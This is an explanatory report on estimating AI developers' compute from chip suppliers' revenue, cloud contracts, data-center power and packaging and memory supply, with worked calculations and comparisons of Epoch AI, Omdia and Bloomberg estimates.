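# Estimating a rival AI lab's compute from chip purchases and cloud contracts

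## What is being estimated, and from which records

AI developers train and run their models on accelerators, chips built for AI computation. Nvidia's GPUs are the most common, while Google designs its own, the TPU, and Amazon designs the Trainium. A developer's compute is the stock of accelerators it can use. It limits how large a model the developer can train and how many customers it can serve. Few developers publish the figure, so outsiders estimate it from other companies' records: chip suppliers' sales, cloud companies' accounts, leases and data centers' power capacity.

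Investors want estimates of a lab's compute because compute is the largest expense of a company like Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.6 billion on it in the second quarter of 2026, nearly half its revenue. Governments need chip counts to run export policy. Since January 2026 the United States has allowed some sales to China of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, provided that they do not reduce the supply left for American customers. The research institute Epoch AI, in its *AI chip components documentation*, offers its data as a way to check that condition. Competing labs want to know how soon a rival could train a larger model. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent it chips while selling AI products of their own, may "gain insight"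 into how much compute it needs. If a developer promised to keep its compute under some limit, anyone checking that promise would need an estimate that did not rest on the developer's word.

A small group of organizations makes these estimates. Epoch AI is the most open of them, and in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) it derives each developer's total from company disclosures, press reports and other analysts' work. Omdia, a market research firm, sells counts of the servers and chips that large buyers receive. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, sells subscribers its models of chip production and data centers. Bank analysts forecast chip shipments and spending for clients who trade the suppliers' shares. Independent research firms make similar estimates. Peterson (2026), writing for 22V Research, used Anthropic's announced deals to estimate that it had 2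 gigawatts (GW) of capacity at the start of 2026 and would have more than 30 by the end of the decade. The labs also estimate each other's compute, and OpenAI gave its investors a figure for Anthropic. Agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI uses both SemiAnalysis's work and OpenAI's figure as inputs.

### From the foundry to the developer

TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, manufactures the accelerators that Nvidia designs. It prints the processors on silicon wafers and joins them to stacks of fast memory in a packaging process called CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates wafer supply from TSMC's wafer revenue, packaging capacity from reported benchmarks in wafers per month, and memory supply from the memory makers' disclosures. Together, these estimates give an upper limit on how many accelerators can exist in a given quarter, but they don't show who gets them.

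The chip designer's main record is revenue. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion from data centers for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, with $60.1 billion from hyperscale customers and $47.5 billion from everyone else, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and data-center companies: Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. For most chips and periods, designers do not disclose how many units they sold, so Epoch AI starts its Nvidia and AMD counts from revenue, and any error in the revenue carries into the counts. This matters somewhat because the press reported in November 2026 that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is looking into Nvidia's accounting. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*, the inquiry is at an early stage and could end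 without charges. Nobody outside it has established its precise focus, and it is not yet a reason to revise the counts.

Nvidia often ships to a server maker, such as Foxconn or Dell, which builds the chips into racks. Nvidia books its revenue when it delivers the chips to the server maker, as Epoch AI points out, and the company that will eventually run them may still be waiting. Server makers produce shipment data and, in Taiwan, monthly sales reports.

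The cloud company that buys the racks records their cost as capital expenditure (capex), the money a company spends on long-lived assets. Capex also includes land, buildings, power equipment and ordinary servers, so by itself it gives only a loose upper bound on chip purchases. Data center buildings are easier to observe, and Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company disclosures to estimate how much computing equipment a site can power. In addition to the hyperscalers, dozens of smaller companies called neoclouds mainly rent out AI chips. The largest, CoreWeave, has about 850 megawatts (MW) of active capacity.

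A developer's own capital spending is nearly useless as a guide to its compute. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports both figures, which come from Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public.

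A developer's commitments also appear in its cloud providers' accounts. Cloud companies report a contract backlog, the value of signed customer contracts they have not yet delivered, which US accounts call remaining performance obligations. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft at $44.9 billion, to Amazon at $110 billion and to Google at $121.3 billion. Each company's backlog is therefore at least as large as Anthropic's commitment to it.

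Until Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, its suppliers' filings were among the best evidence about the company. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, goes through them one by one. SpaceX disclosed a contract worth $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, which either side can cancel on ninety days' notice. TeraWulf, a data-center company, disclosed a twenty-year lease of roughly 401 MW in Kentucky. But CoreWeave announced a deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a press release and did not mention it in any of its SEC filings.

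### H100-equivalents and IT power

Accelerators differ too much in speed for a plain count to mean anything, so estimators convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). The H100 is the Nvidia chip that dominated sales in 2023 and 2024. Its rated speed is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and every other chip counts in proportion:

H100e = number of chips × (rated 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion)

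Amazon's Trainium2 is rated at 1,299 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.656 of an H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts about 700,000 of these chips at the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic. That is roughly 460,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), close to Epoch's own figure of 470,000.

When estimators don't know how many chips a data center has, they often start from electricity. IT power is the peak draw of the computing equipment, without cooling and other facility loads. In Epoch AI's model, each H100 accounts for 1,275 watts of server power plus 14 percent for other equipment, for a total of 1,453 watts. A site with 100 MW of IT power can therefore run about 68,800 H100s. The same site could instead run about 47,800 GB200s, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, at 2,090 watts each. Each GB200 counts as 2.53 H100 equivalents (H100e), so the site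 would have about 121,000 H100e. An estimator who knows the power but guesses the wrong chip can be off by a factor of 1.8 in estimating the site's compute.

Press reports also mix IT power with two other measures. The power rating of the chips alone is lower because it omits the rest of the server; a whole data center draws about twice that rating. Facility power is higher, and Epoch AI puts it at 1.1 to 1.7 times IT power. If the 100 MW in a news story is the facility's total, 59 to 91 MW reaches the computing equipment.

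H100e measures a chip's rated speed, taken from its specification sheet. Real workloads run slower, and how much slower depends on the software and the chip, so a comparison between a fleet of Trainiums and a fleet of Nvidia GPUs is rougher than the shared unit implies. H100e also doesn't account for memory or networking. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, a large advantage in running big models, but each counts as one H100e. Similarly, 100,000 chips on one fast network can train a single model together far more easily than the same chips spread over twenty sites, but the H100e total is the same.

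### Ordered, sold, running, available

Reports about "how many chips" a company or country has may refer to any of four quantities, and the differences between them are large.

Orders can include chips that have not been made yet. IFP, a Washington think tank, cites reports that Chinese buyers had ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, when Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 in inventory, so most of the ordered chips had yet to be made. Nvidia's commitments to its own suppliers also rose recently, from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's summary. Cloud contracts raise the same difficulty over longer periods. Anthropic's amended prospectus put its purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the part due in the next twelve months as $70.7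 billion, or about 8 percent. Dividing the full sum by the price of a chip would therefore count hardware that has not been designed yet.

A chip counts as sold once its supplier has booked the revenue. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total of chips sold at about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025. Fewer were running because of the deployment lag, the time between a chip's recorded sale and its first use in a data center. If the lag was one quarter, about 16 million H100e were running, and if it was two quarters, about 12 million. The lag is itself an estimate, and changing it from one quarter to two lowers the number running by 25%.

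Any one lab could use far less. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates, mainly from power figures OpenAI had published, that the company could use a median of 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. Under the model, there is a 90 percent chance that the true value is between 1.25 and 2.19 million. The median is about 9 percent of the chips ever sold, or between 11 and 15 percent of those running.

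### Owner and user

OpenAI owned almost none of those chips. A chip's owner is the company that holds the hardware, and its user is the developer that runs models on it. In 2026 OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Epoch AI divides the world's chips by owner and counts rented chips under the cloud company, so neither lab has a sizable entry.

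A lab can gain or lose the use of chips without any change in who owns them. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis of about 300,000 H100e. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and by then part of SpaceX, had built it for its own models. The deal moved a large block of compute from one lab to a competitor, but a table of owners would show no change. Ownership can also be hard to determine. capefearadvisors describes a financing vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The vehicle has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion.

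Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, has the opposite problem: its parent owns an enormous fleet and the lab gets an undisclosed part of it. Epoch AI starts from roughly 5 million H100e that Google owned at the end of 2025 and takes 69 percent of it, or 3.42 million, as running. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has said that around half of its machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud. DeepMind's models use some of that half, since businesses buy access to them through the cloud service, and Epoch AI guesses 35 percent. For the other half, which also runs Google's advertising and search, it guesses 57 percent. The lab's share of the whole is then

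0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

and 46 percent of 3.42 million is about 1.58 million H100e. The two guesses do most of the damage to the precision: the 90% interval runs from 1.01 to 2.55 million. SemiAnalysis has put DeepMind's training work alone at roughly 40 percent of Google's compute, which fits a total of 46 percent or more but hardly settles it. Google owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI rented, and it remains unclear which of the two labs had more to work with.

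It can be unclear who counts as a chip's user when a cloud company sells access to a lab's models. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, on chips that OpenAI neither pays for nor controls, and Epoch AI leaves those chips out of OpenAI's total. Amazon and Google sell access to Claude in much the same way, but Anthropic pays for the computing and books all the revenue, and Epoch AI counts those chips as Anthropic's. Epoch AI estimates that the choice of whether to include such chips may change either lab's total by 10 to 25 percent.

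## 2023 to 2024: counting chips from what suppliers sold

When demand for AI chips rose sharply in 2023, the most useful record was the quarterly revenue of Nvidia, which sold most of them. Analysts who knew roughly what a chip cost could use that revenue to estimate how many chips Nvidia had sold.

### From revenue to chips

The calculation removes everything from the supplier's revenue that isn't chips, divides the remainder among the models on sale, and then divides by price:

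chips of one model = (data-center revenue − networking − software and cloud services) × the model's share ÷ its average price

Tom's Hardware, in *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3*, reported that Nvidia's data-center revenue was $14.5 billion from August to October 2023. Some of this came from the cables and switches that connect chips to each other. Over the full fiscal year, computing products brought in $38.9 billion of the $47.5 billion in data-center revenue, or 82 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its AI Chip Sales data. The same share of the quarter's revenue is $11.9 billion, or $11.5 billion after subtracting 3 percent for software and cloud services.

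Nvidia doesn't publish sales by model, but its executives say a good deal about them on earnings calls. The A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules on China, brought in about 20 percent of the revenue at the time. The older A100 was near the end of its run. If it took another 5 percent, H100s accounted for 75 percent, or $8.64 billion. Epoch AI thinks the average H100 sold for between $27,000 and $35,000 in 2023 and uses a central price of $30,700. The quarter's sales then come to

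$8.64 billion ÷ $30,700 ≈ 281,000 H100s

If the true price was 10 percent lower, the count rises 11 percent, to 313,000. If it was 10 percent higher, the count falls 9 percent, to 256,000. The H100's share of the revenue matters about as much. If that share was 65 percent instead of 75, the count falls to 244,000.

In 2023 outsiders were far from knowing the price to within 10 percent. PC Gamer's *Nvidia sells half a million AI chips* cites estimates of $20,000 to $40,000, and with those prices the same calculation gives between 216,000 and 432,000 H100s. The article used the price range to check a reported count of 500,000, which implied sales of $10 billion to $20 billion, and concluded that the count was consistent with Nvidia's $14.5 billion. But such a wide price range would have fitted many other counts too, and the $14.5 billion included networking sales.

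### The first counts

The count of 500,000 came from Omdia, the market research firm. Omdia had earlier reported that Nvidia shipped 900 tons of H100s in the second quarter of 2023. According to *Nvidia sold 900 tons of H100 GPUs last quarter*, from Tom's Hardware, Omdia calculated that weight from its own estimate that Nvidia had shipped over 300,000 H100s. The weight is therefore not evidence for the number. Epoch AI later estimated shipments for the same quarters from revenue, and its figures are much lower.

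| Quarter of 2023 | H100s, Epoch AI | 90% interval | Omdia's count at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 57,000 | 48,000–67,000 | |
| April to June | 151,000 | 128,000–179,000 | over 300,000 H100s |
| July to September | 260,000 | 219,000–307,000 | nearly 500,000 A100s and H100s |
| October to December | 422,000 | 356,000–501,000 | |

Omdia's spring count is about twice Epoch AI's, and still more than 60 percent higher if Epoch AI's count includes the 32,000 H800s it estimates for the quarter. Nvidia's revenue makes Omdia's count hard to believe. At $30,700 each, 300,000 H100s would have cost $9.2 billion, nearly a quarter of Nvidia's revenue from computing products that fiscal year, and that revenue rose steeply after spring. Omdia also expected sales to stay flat, which would have meant about 1.2 million H100s a year, compared with Epoch AI's four-quarter total of about 1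 million including H800s. Omdia probably overestimated spring sales and then missed the growth, and the two errors largely cancelled out over the full year.

Omdia's autumn count is easier to defend. It combined A100s and H100s, although Tom's Hardware's headline and PC Gamer both reported the figure as half a million H100s. Epoch AI's estimate for July to September, with all four models included, is about 400,000, and Nvidia's fiscal quarter ran a month later, when sales were higher. The count can also be reconciled with revenue. If 500,000 chips brought in $11.5 billion, with A100s at $12,000 and H100s at $30,700, about 295,000 of them were H100s. However, Omdia assigned up to 150,000 H100s each to Microsoft and Meta, which would leave none for other buyers. Either those two allocations were too large or H100s sold for less than Epoch AI assumes. A lower price is possible, since SemiAnalysis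 estimated in May 2023 that the chips inside a server cost about $24,000 each.

### Epoch AI's model and its totals

Epoch AI runs the same calculation for every quarter since 2022, with a range for each input. Its program draws a value from each range, such as a price or a revenue share, computes the chip count, and repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the span that holds 90 percent of the results is the interval. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of these intervals run from about two-thirds of the estimate to one and a half times it. The interval covers only the uncertainty that Epoch AI put into the inputs, so if a whole range is too high or too low, the interval will be misplaced as well.

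Nvidia sells some H100s in eight-chip servers, at a premium of about 38 percent over the bare chips, so revenue from the extra parts can be miscounted as chip revenue. A 2023 article estimated that these servers brought in 20 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue, with companies such as Dell and Supermicro assembling or selling the rest. At that share, the extra parts account for less than 10 percent of data-center revenue. Epoch AI widens its price ranges to allow for them instead of modeling them separately.

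AMD is Nvidia's main competitor in selling accelerators on the open market, but even its accelerator revenue has to be estimated, because AMD reports one data-center figure that also includes ordinary server processors. Epoch AI bases its estimate on a few remarks by the company, mainly that accelerators brought in over $5 billion of the division's $12.6 billion in revenue in 2024.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a first world total of more than 15 million H100e in January 2026. Including sales through the end of 2025 brings the total to the 20 million already mentioned, over half of it sold in 2025. The total leaves out chips from some designers, such as the in-house chips of Meta and Microsoft. Epoch AI thinks the missing chips would add less than 10 percent. The total also includes chips that have since failed or been retired.

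Suppliers shipped about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Nvidia supplied 2.96 million, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that quarterly sales have since kept growing at about 2.5 times a year. Extending the total at that pace gives roughly 33 million H100e by the middle of 2026. This is an extrapolation, and sales may have slowed between chip generations. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recorded no revenue from Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, by the end of July.

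Even a correct total in H100e understates how much more work newer chips can do. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in one year, while rated 8-bit speed grew 2.6 times.

### Google's and Amazon's own chips

Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Neither Google nor Broadcom publishes the number of TPUs sold, but Broadcom reports its revenue from AI chips, which was about $20 billion in fiscal 2025. Its executives have said that custom accelerators bring in about 65 percent of that revenue, which comes to about $13 billion. Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion of this to Google.

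No market price exists for a chip with one buyer, so Epoch AI estimates what a TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

The seventh-generation TPU (v7) costs Broadcom about $5,000 to produce. Google would pay $12,500 per chip if Broadcom's gross margin were 60 percent, $10,000 if it were 50 percent and $14,300 if it were 65 percent. Epoch AI's median estimate of the price is $12,000. One semiconductor research firm estimated $8,000, at which the same money would buy 50 percent more chips than at Epoch AI's median.

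The mix of generations has an even larger effect on compute. If Google had spent the whole $12 billion on a single generation at Epoch AI's median prices, it would have received:

| TPU | Price | H100e per chip | Chips | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $2,700 | 0.20 | 4.4 million | 0.9 million |
| v5p | $6,000 | 0.46 | 2.0 million | 0.9 million |
| v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | 2.9 million | 2.7 million |
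| v7 | $12,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 million | 2.3 million |

Google doesn't disclose its mix of TPU generations, so Epoch AI estimates it mostly from conversations with experts. In January 2026, some of these experts persuaded Epoch AI that Google had moved to new generations faster than the model assumed. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the resulting revision, which also lowered the assumed margins, raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5 percent and their estimated compute by 36 percent.

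Broadcom's revenue has since become harder to divide by customer, because analysts can no longer assume that nearly all of its custom-chip revenue comes from Google. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that by September 2026 Broadcom was also shipping OpenAI's first chips and had a one-gigawatt deployment for Anthropic under way. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in a single quarter of 2026.

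Amazon's Trainium has no revenue figure that would support the same calculation. Epoch AI first estimated the number of Trainium2 chips from buildings. Satellite images and Amazon's statements suggested that about 1.03 million were running at the end of 2025 on Anthropic's Indiana campus and a second one in Mississippi. Epoch AI then scaled up. It assumed that the two campuses held 70 to 85 percent of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and that Anthropic used 60 to 90 percent of all of them. With the middle of each range, the total is

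1.03 million ÷ 0.775 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.8 million

Epoch AI's version of this model gives 1.9 million chips, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. In January 2026 Epoch AI published a higher estimate, 2.5 million, and noted in its data table that it was "relatively confident" the total was above 2 million. On 5 February Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", so the published estimate was too high by a factor of 1.8. Epoch AI had said it was least confident about its estimates for these chips.

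Amazon's figure is ambiguous because "landed" could mean delivered or running, and the announcement came five weeks after the end of the year. Neither ambiguity comes close to explaining a gap of 1.1 million chips. Given Amazon's figure, if the estimate for the two campuses was right, they held 74 percent of all Trainium2 chips, which requires both of Epoch AI's shares to be near the top of their ranges. Otherwise, the campuses had fewer chips than the satellite images suggested. The correction removed about 720,000 H100e, which is less than 4 percent of the world total but a far larger part of any estimate for Anthropic.

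### Packaging and memory

An accelerator needs TSMC's CoWoS packaging and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in March 2026 that shortages of these two inputs, rather than of processors, limited AI chip production in 2025. Estimates of packaging and memory supply therefore put a ceiling on chip counts, and they come from different companies' records.

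TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip components data estimates it from trade reports. These put capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later, and Epoch AI draws a straight line between them. This gives 188,000 to 216,000 wafers for the last three months of 2025. Epoch AI then compares its capacity estimates with the number of wafers needed to make the chips in its own counts. Since a chip enters packaging about eight weeks before its sale, Epoch AI assigns two-thirds of each quarter's wafer demand to the quarter before.

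Epoch AI estimates the size of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) market in dollars. The memory makers SK Hynix and Micron have said roughly how much they earn from HBM, and the research firm Counterpoint estimates their market shares. If a supplier with half the market earned $3 billion, for example, the whole market was worth $6 billion. The quarterly estimates add up to $18.4 billion for 2024 and $35.1 billion for 2025, close to Micron's market totals of $18 billion and $35 billion. Epoch AI checked its estimates against those totals while making them, so the match is not independent confirmation.

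Epoch AI counts processor wafers by dividing revenue by price, just as it counts chips. TSMC earned $8 billion from its most advanced wafers in the last quarter of 2025, and at $20,000 each that is 400,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000. Epoch AI's estimates for the other quarters of 2025 were 6 to 13 percent higher than SemiAnalysis's, perhaps because Epoch AI assumes a fixed price while the actual average price changed.

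These comparisons can show that a chip count is too high, because the chips would have needed more packaging or memory than existed. They are worse at showing that a count is too low. A low count would make some capacity look unused, and an analyst couldn't tell whether TSMC's lines had been idle or had been packaging chips missing from the count.

Packaging data gave the better estimate for Trainium2. In February 2025 Morgan Stanley used the packaging capacity allotted to Amazon to forecast that TSMC would produce 1.1 million of the chips that year. SemiAnalysis put 2025 production at about 80 percent of the total to date. Together these figures imply a total of just under 1.4 million, almost exactly what Amazon announced a year later. Epoch AI had treated the forecast as quite uncertain because of its age.

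### Chips made but not sold, and sold but not running

A count from revenue leaves out chips the supplier has made but not yet sold. In January 2026 Nvidia had $21.4 billion of inventory, made up of $8.8 billion of finished products, $8.8 billion of products still in manufacture and $3.8 billion of materials. Accountants record inventory at what it cost to make, so dividing it by a selling price gives far too few chips. Dividing Nvidia's finished stock by $37,000, a typical price for a Blackwell chip, would give 240,000 chips. Epoch AI instead takes the share that belongs to data-center GPUs, 70 to 80 percent, and divides it by production cost. A B200, the first main Blackwell chip, costs about $6,400 to make, so the finished stock alone would be about a million chips.

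A million is probably too high, since the later B300 costs more to make, but the stock was clearly large compared with a quarter's sales. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia sells such stock within about three months. The 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly held for Chinese buyers are an exception because their sale needed export approval. A count based on packaging should be higher than one based on sales because it includes much of Nvidia's inventory. TSMC has already packaged the finished chips, and Epoch AI estimates that about 70 percent of those still being made have at least entered the packaging line.

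Chips start running some time after they are sold. Even if this deployment lag was only half a quarter, shorter than the lags considered earlier, around 2.3 million of the H100e sold would not yet have been running at the end of 2025. The share not yet running is larger when sales grow faster. The lag also affects the mix of chips a developer has. Epoch AI converts OpenAI's power capacity into chips using Nvidia's sales mix, with an allowance for the delay. A longer delay means a fleet with more old chips and less compute per megawatt.

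### Dies, packages and Nvidia's own figures

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs, the generation of the H100 and H200, and 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October. The two totals use different units because Huang counted each processor die in a Blackwell package as a GPU. A package, which a customer buys as one chip, has two dies, so the Blackwell total equals 3 million packages, the usual unit.

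The slide explained this in small print, but readers could also have worked it out from Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia sold $11 billion of Blackwell products in the quarter that ended in January 2025, and its computing revenue for the next three quarters was $111 billion. Even if all of that revenue had come from Blackwell, 6 million packages would have sold for only about $20,000 each, below the reported prices of $30,000 and up. Three million packages would have sold for at most $41,000 each, which is plausible.

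Others have also mixed up the units. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) says it counts Blackwell chips by dies, "so one NVL72 rack equals 72 GPUs". But the NVL72, Nvidia's standard Blackwell rack, holds 72 packages and 144 dies. The index evidently counts packages but calls them dies, so a reader who halved its numbers to convert dies to packages would undercount the chips by half.

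Once both counts use the same units, Huang's totals can be used to test the revenue method. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips, 8 percent more than Nvidia's figure, and 2.54 million Blackwells, 15 percent fewer. Its combined total is within 3 percent of Nvidia's 7 million. The compute total is a little further off, about 7 percent below Nvidia's, because the model undercounts Blackwells, the faster chips, each equivalent to 2.53 H100e.

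The Hopper result is weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch AI found a bug that had made its program use higher prices than intended. Fixing the bug pushed the Hopper count further above Nvidia's figure, so, according to its changelog, Epoch AI raised its price assumptions until the count was almost back where it had been. Because Epoch AI adjusted the prices to fit Nvidia's total, comparing the count with that total can't show whether the prices are right.

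Huang's round numbers also don't quite match Nvidia's accounts. He said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue to Hoppers, which would be about 5 million chips at that price. Rounding may explain part of the difference, and some of the money may have paid for server parts or for cheaper GPUs that Epoch AI doesn't count separately.

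The Blackwell shortfall is the more informative result. Rounding doesn't explain it, since 2.54 million packages contain about 5 million dies, and the head of a listed company is unlikely to round 5 million up to 6 million. Epoch AI didn't resolve the difference, but it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell, or set the Blackwell price too high.

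## 2024: dividing the chips among buyers

Nvidia's revenue shows roughly how many chips it sold but not who ended up with them. Its regulatory filings give the revenue shares of its largest customers without naming them, and many of those customers are server makers that pass the chips on. Even Nvidia has to estimate what the companies further down the chain bought. It works from purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data, according to Epoch AI's methodology for its AI Chip Owners data. Outsiders splitting the 2024 total by buyer mostly rely on Omdia's estimate of chip counts and Bloomberg's estimate of revenue shares.

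### Omdia's counts and Bloomberg's shares

In December 2024 the Financial Times published Omdia's estimates of how many Hopper chips each large buyer had bought that year. Today in the Markets' *Microsoft acquires twice as many Nvidia AI chips as tech rivals* reproduces the report, which gives 485,000 for Microsoft, 224,000 for Meta, 196,000 for Amazon and 169,000 for Google. Epoch AI cites an Omdia figure of 125,000 for Oracle. Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft bought twice as many Nvidia Hopper GPUs as other big tech* gives about 200,000 for xAI and Tesla together.

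ByteDance and Tencent each ordered about 230,000 chips, and Fortune (2024) ranked them as Nvidia's largest customers after Microsoft by number of chips. But their orders included the H20, a slower Hopper chip that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules, so they would probably rank lower by computing power.

The Financial Times report describes Omdia's method in one sentence. Omdia analyzes companies' published capital spending, server shipments and "supply chain intelligence". The report doesn't explain how Omdia weighs these against each other and gives no error range for any count.

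The same report allows a rough check of these chip counts. Omdia put Microsoft's 2024 server spending at $31 billion. Microsoft's 485,000 Hoppers would cost $14.6 billion at about $30,000 each, or 47 percent of that spending. Omdia put Nvidia's share of all server spending worldwide at 43 percent, and Microsoft was buying more heavily for AI than most, so 47 percent is believable. Amazon's 196,000 chips, at the same price, would account for only 23 percent of its $26 billion. That is also believable, because Amazon buys many ordinary servers and designs its own accelerators. Since Omdia produced both the chip counts and the spending figures, the check shows only that they are consistent with each other.

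CoreWeave bought GPUs on a similar scale to some of the hyperscalers. It disclosed that it had 53,000 at the end of 2023 and 250,000 a year later. Nearly all of the 197,000 it added were Hoppers, so it bought about as many Hoppers as Omdia counted for Amazon and more than Omdia counted for Google.

Bloomberg's analysts estimated each buyer's share of Nvidia's total revenue rather than the number of chips it bought. Through January 2025, they attributed 19 percent to Microsoft, 9.3 percent to Meta, 7.5 percent to Amazon and 5.6 percent to Google's parent, Alphabet. Less is public about their method. Epoch AI, in an earlier analysis of who owned the chips sold by mid-2024, describes the Bloomberg data as tech companies' capital expenditure on Nvidia products. The companies don't publish that number, so Bloomberg must have estimated it. Omdia also used capital spending, so the two estimates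 may share some errors.

To compare them, Epoch AI converts Omdia's counts into revenue shares. It assumes that the five hyperscalers together accounted for 45 percent of Nvidia's revenue and divides that in proportion to the counts. Microsoft had 485,000 of their 1,199,000 chips, so its share is

0.45 × 485,000 ÷ 1,199,000 = 18 percent

| Buyer | Omdia's 2024 count | Omdia, as share of Nvidia's revenue | Bloomberg, August 2024 | Bloomberg, January 2025 | Epoch AI, share of data-center revenue in 2025 |
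|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 18% | 19% | 19% | 21% |
| Meta | 224,000 | 8.4% | 10% | 9.3% | 13% |
| Amazon | 196,000 | 7.4% | 6% | 7.5% | 9% |
| Google | 169,000 | 6.3% | 7% | 5.6% | 9% |
| Oracle | 125,000 | 4.7% | | | 7–8% |

Omdia's and Bloomberg's figures match closely partly because Epoch AI chose the 45 percent to agree with Bloomberg's total, so only the proportions can be meaningfully compared. The two sources agree well on Microsoft and Meta. Microsoft bought 2.2 times as much as Meta by Omdia's count and 2.0 times as much by Bloomberg's latest shares. They agree less well on Amazon and Google. Amazon bought 1.2 times as much as Google according to Omdia and 1.3 times as much according to Bloomberg's January 2025 figures, but five months earlier Bloomberg had put Google ahead.

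Epoch AI did not use Omdia's counts directly because Omdia's figure for all of Nvidia's sales in 2024 was well below Epoch AI's own. The gap may be due to Omdia's figure covering only part of the year.

### Nvidia's statements about its largest customers

Nvidia's executives regularly say what share of data-center revenue comes from the company's biggest customers as a group. Cloud providers accounted for about 45 percent in the quarter that ended in July 2024, and "large cloud service providers" accounted for about 50 percent in the quarters that ended in January, April and July 2025. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia said "hyperscalers" made up slightly over 50 percent.

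These statements probably cover different companies, so their similar percentages may not mean that the share stayed flat. Epoch AI counts Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle as the large cloud providers, but not Meta, which bought its chips for its own use. The later figure includes Meta, because Nvidia's finance chief said it covered the top five cloud providers and hyperscalers. If the other four had about 50 percent for most of 2025, adding Meta brings the share to about 60 percent, which then fell to just over 50 percent in a single quarter. Nvidia also said that its other customers led the growth in that quarter.

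Epoch AI uses these group totals to correct the analysts' shares. It averages Omdia's and Bloomberg's estimates, which gives 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue for Microsoft, 9.5 for Meta, and 7 each for Amazon and Google. Data centers brought in about 88 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, and the hyperscalers presumably bought no gaming hardware, so dividing by 0.88 gives their shares of data-center revenue, which are 21 percent for Microsoft, 11 for Meta, and 8 each for Amazon and Google.

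For 2025, those shares are too small to match what Nvidia said. Microsoft, Amazon and Google total 37 percent. Even with 8 percent for Oracle, the four would reach only 45 percent, and Nvidia put them at about 50. Epoch AI sets Oracle at 7 to 8 percent, raises Amazon and Google to about 9 percent each, and leaves Microsoft at 21 percent. It also raises Meta to 13 percent, based on other evidence. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, it lowers all five shares so that they total 53 percent.

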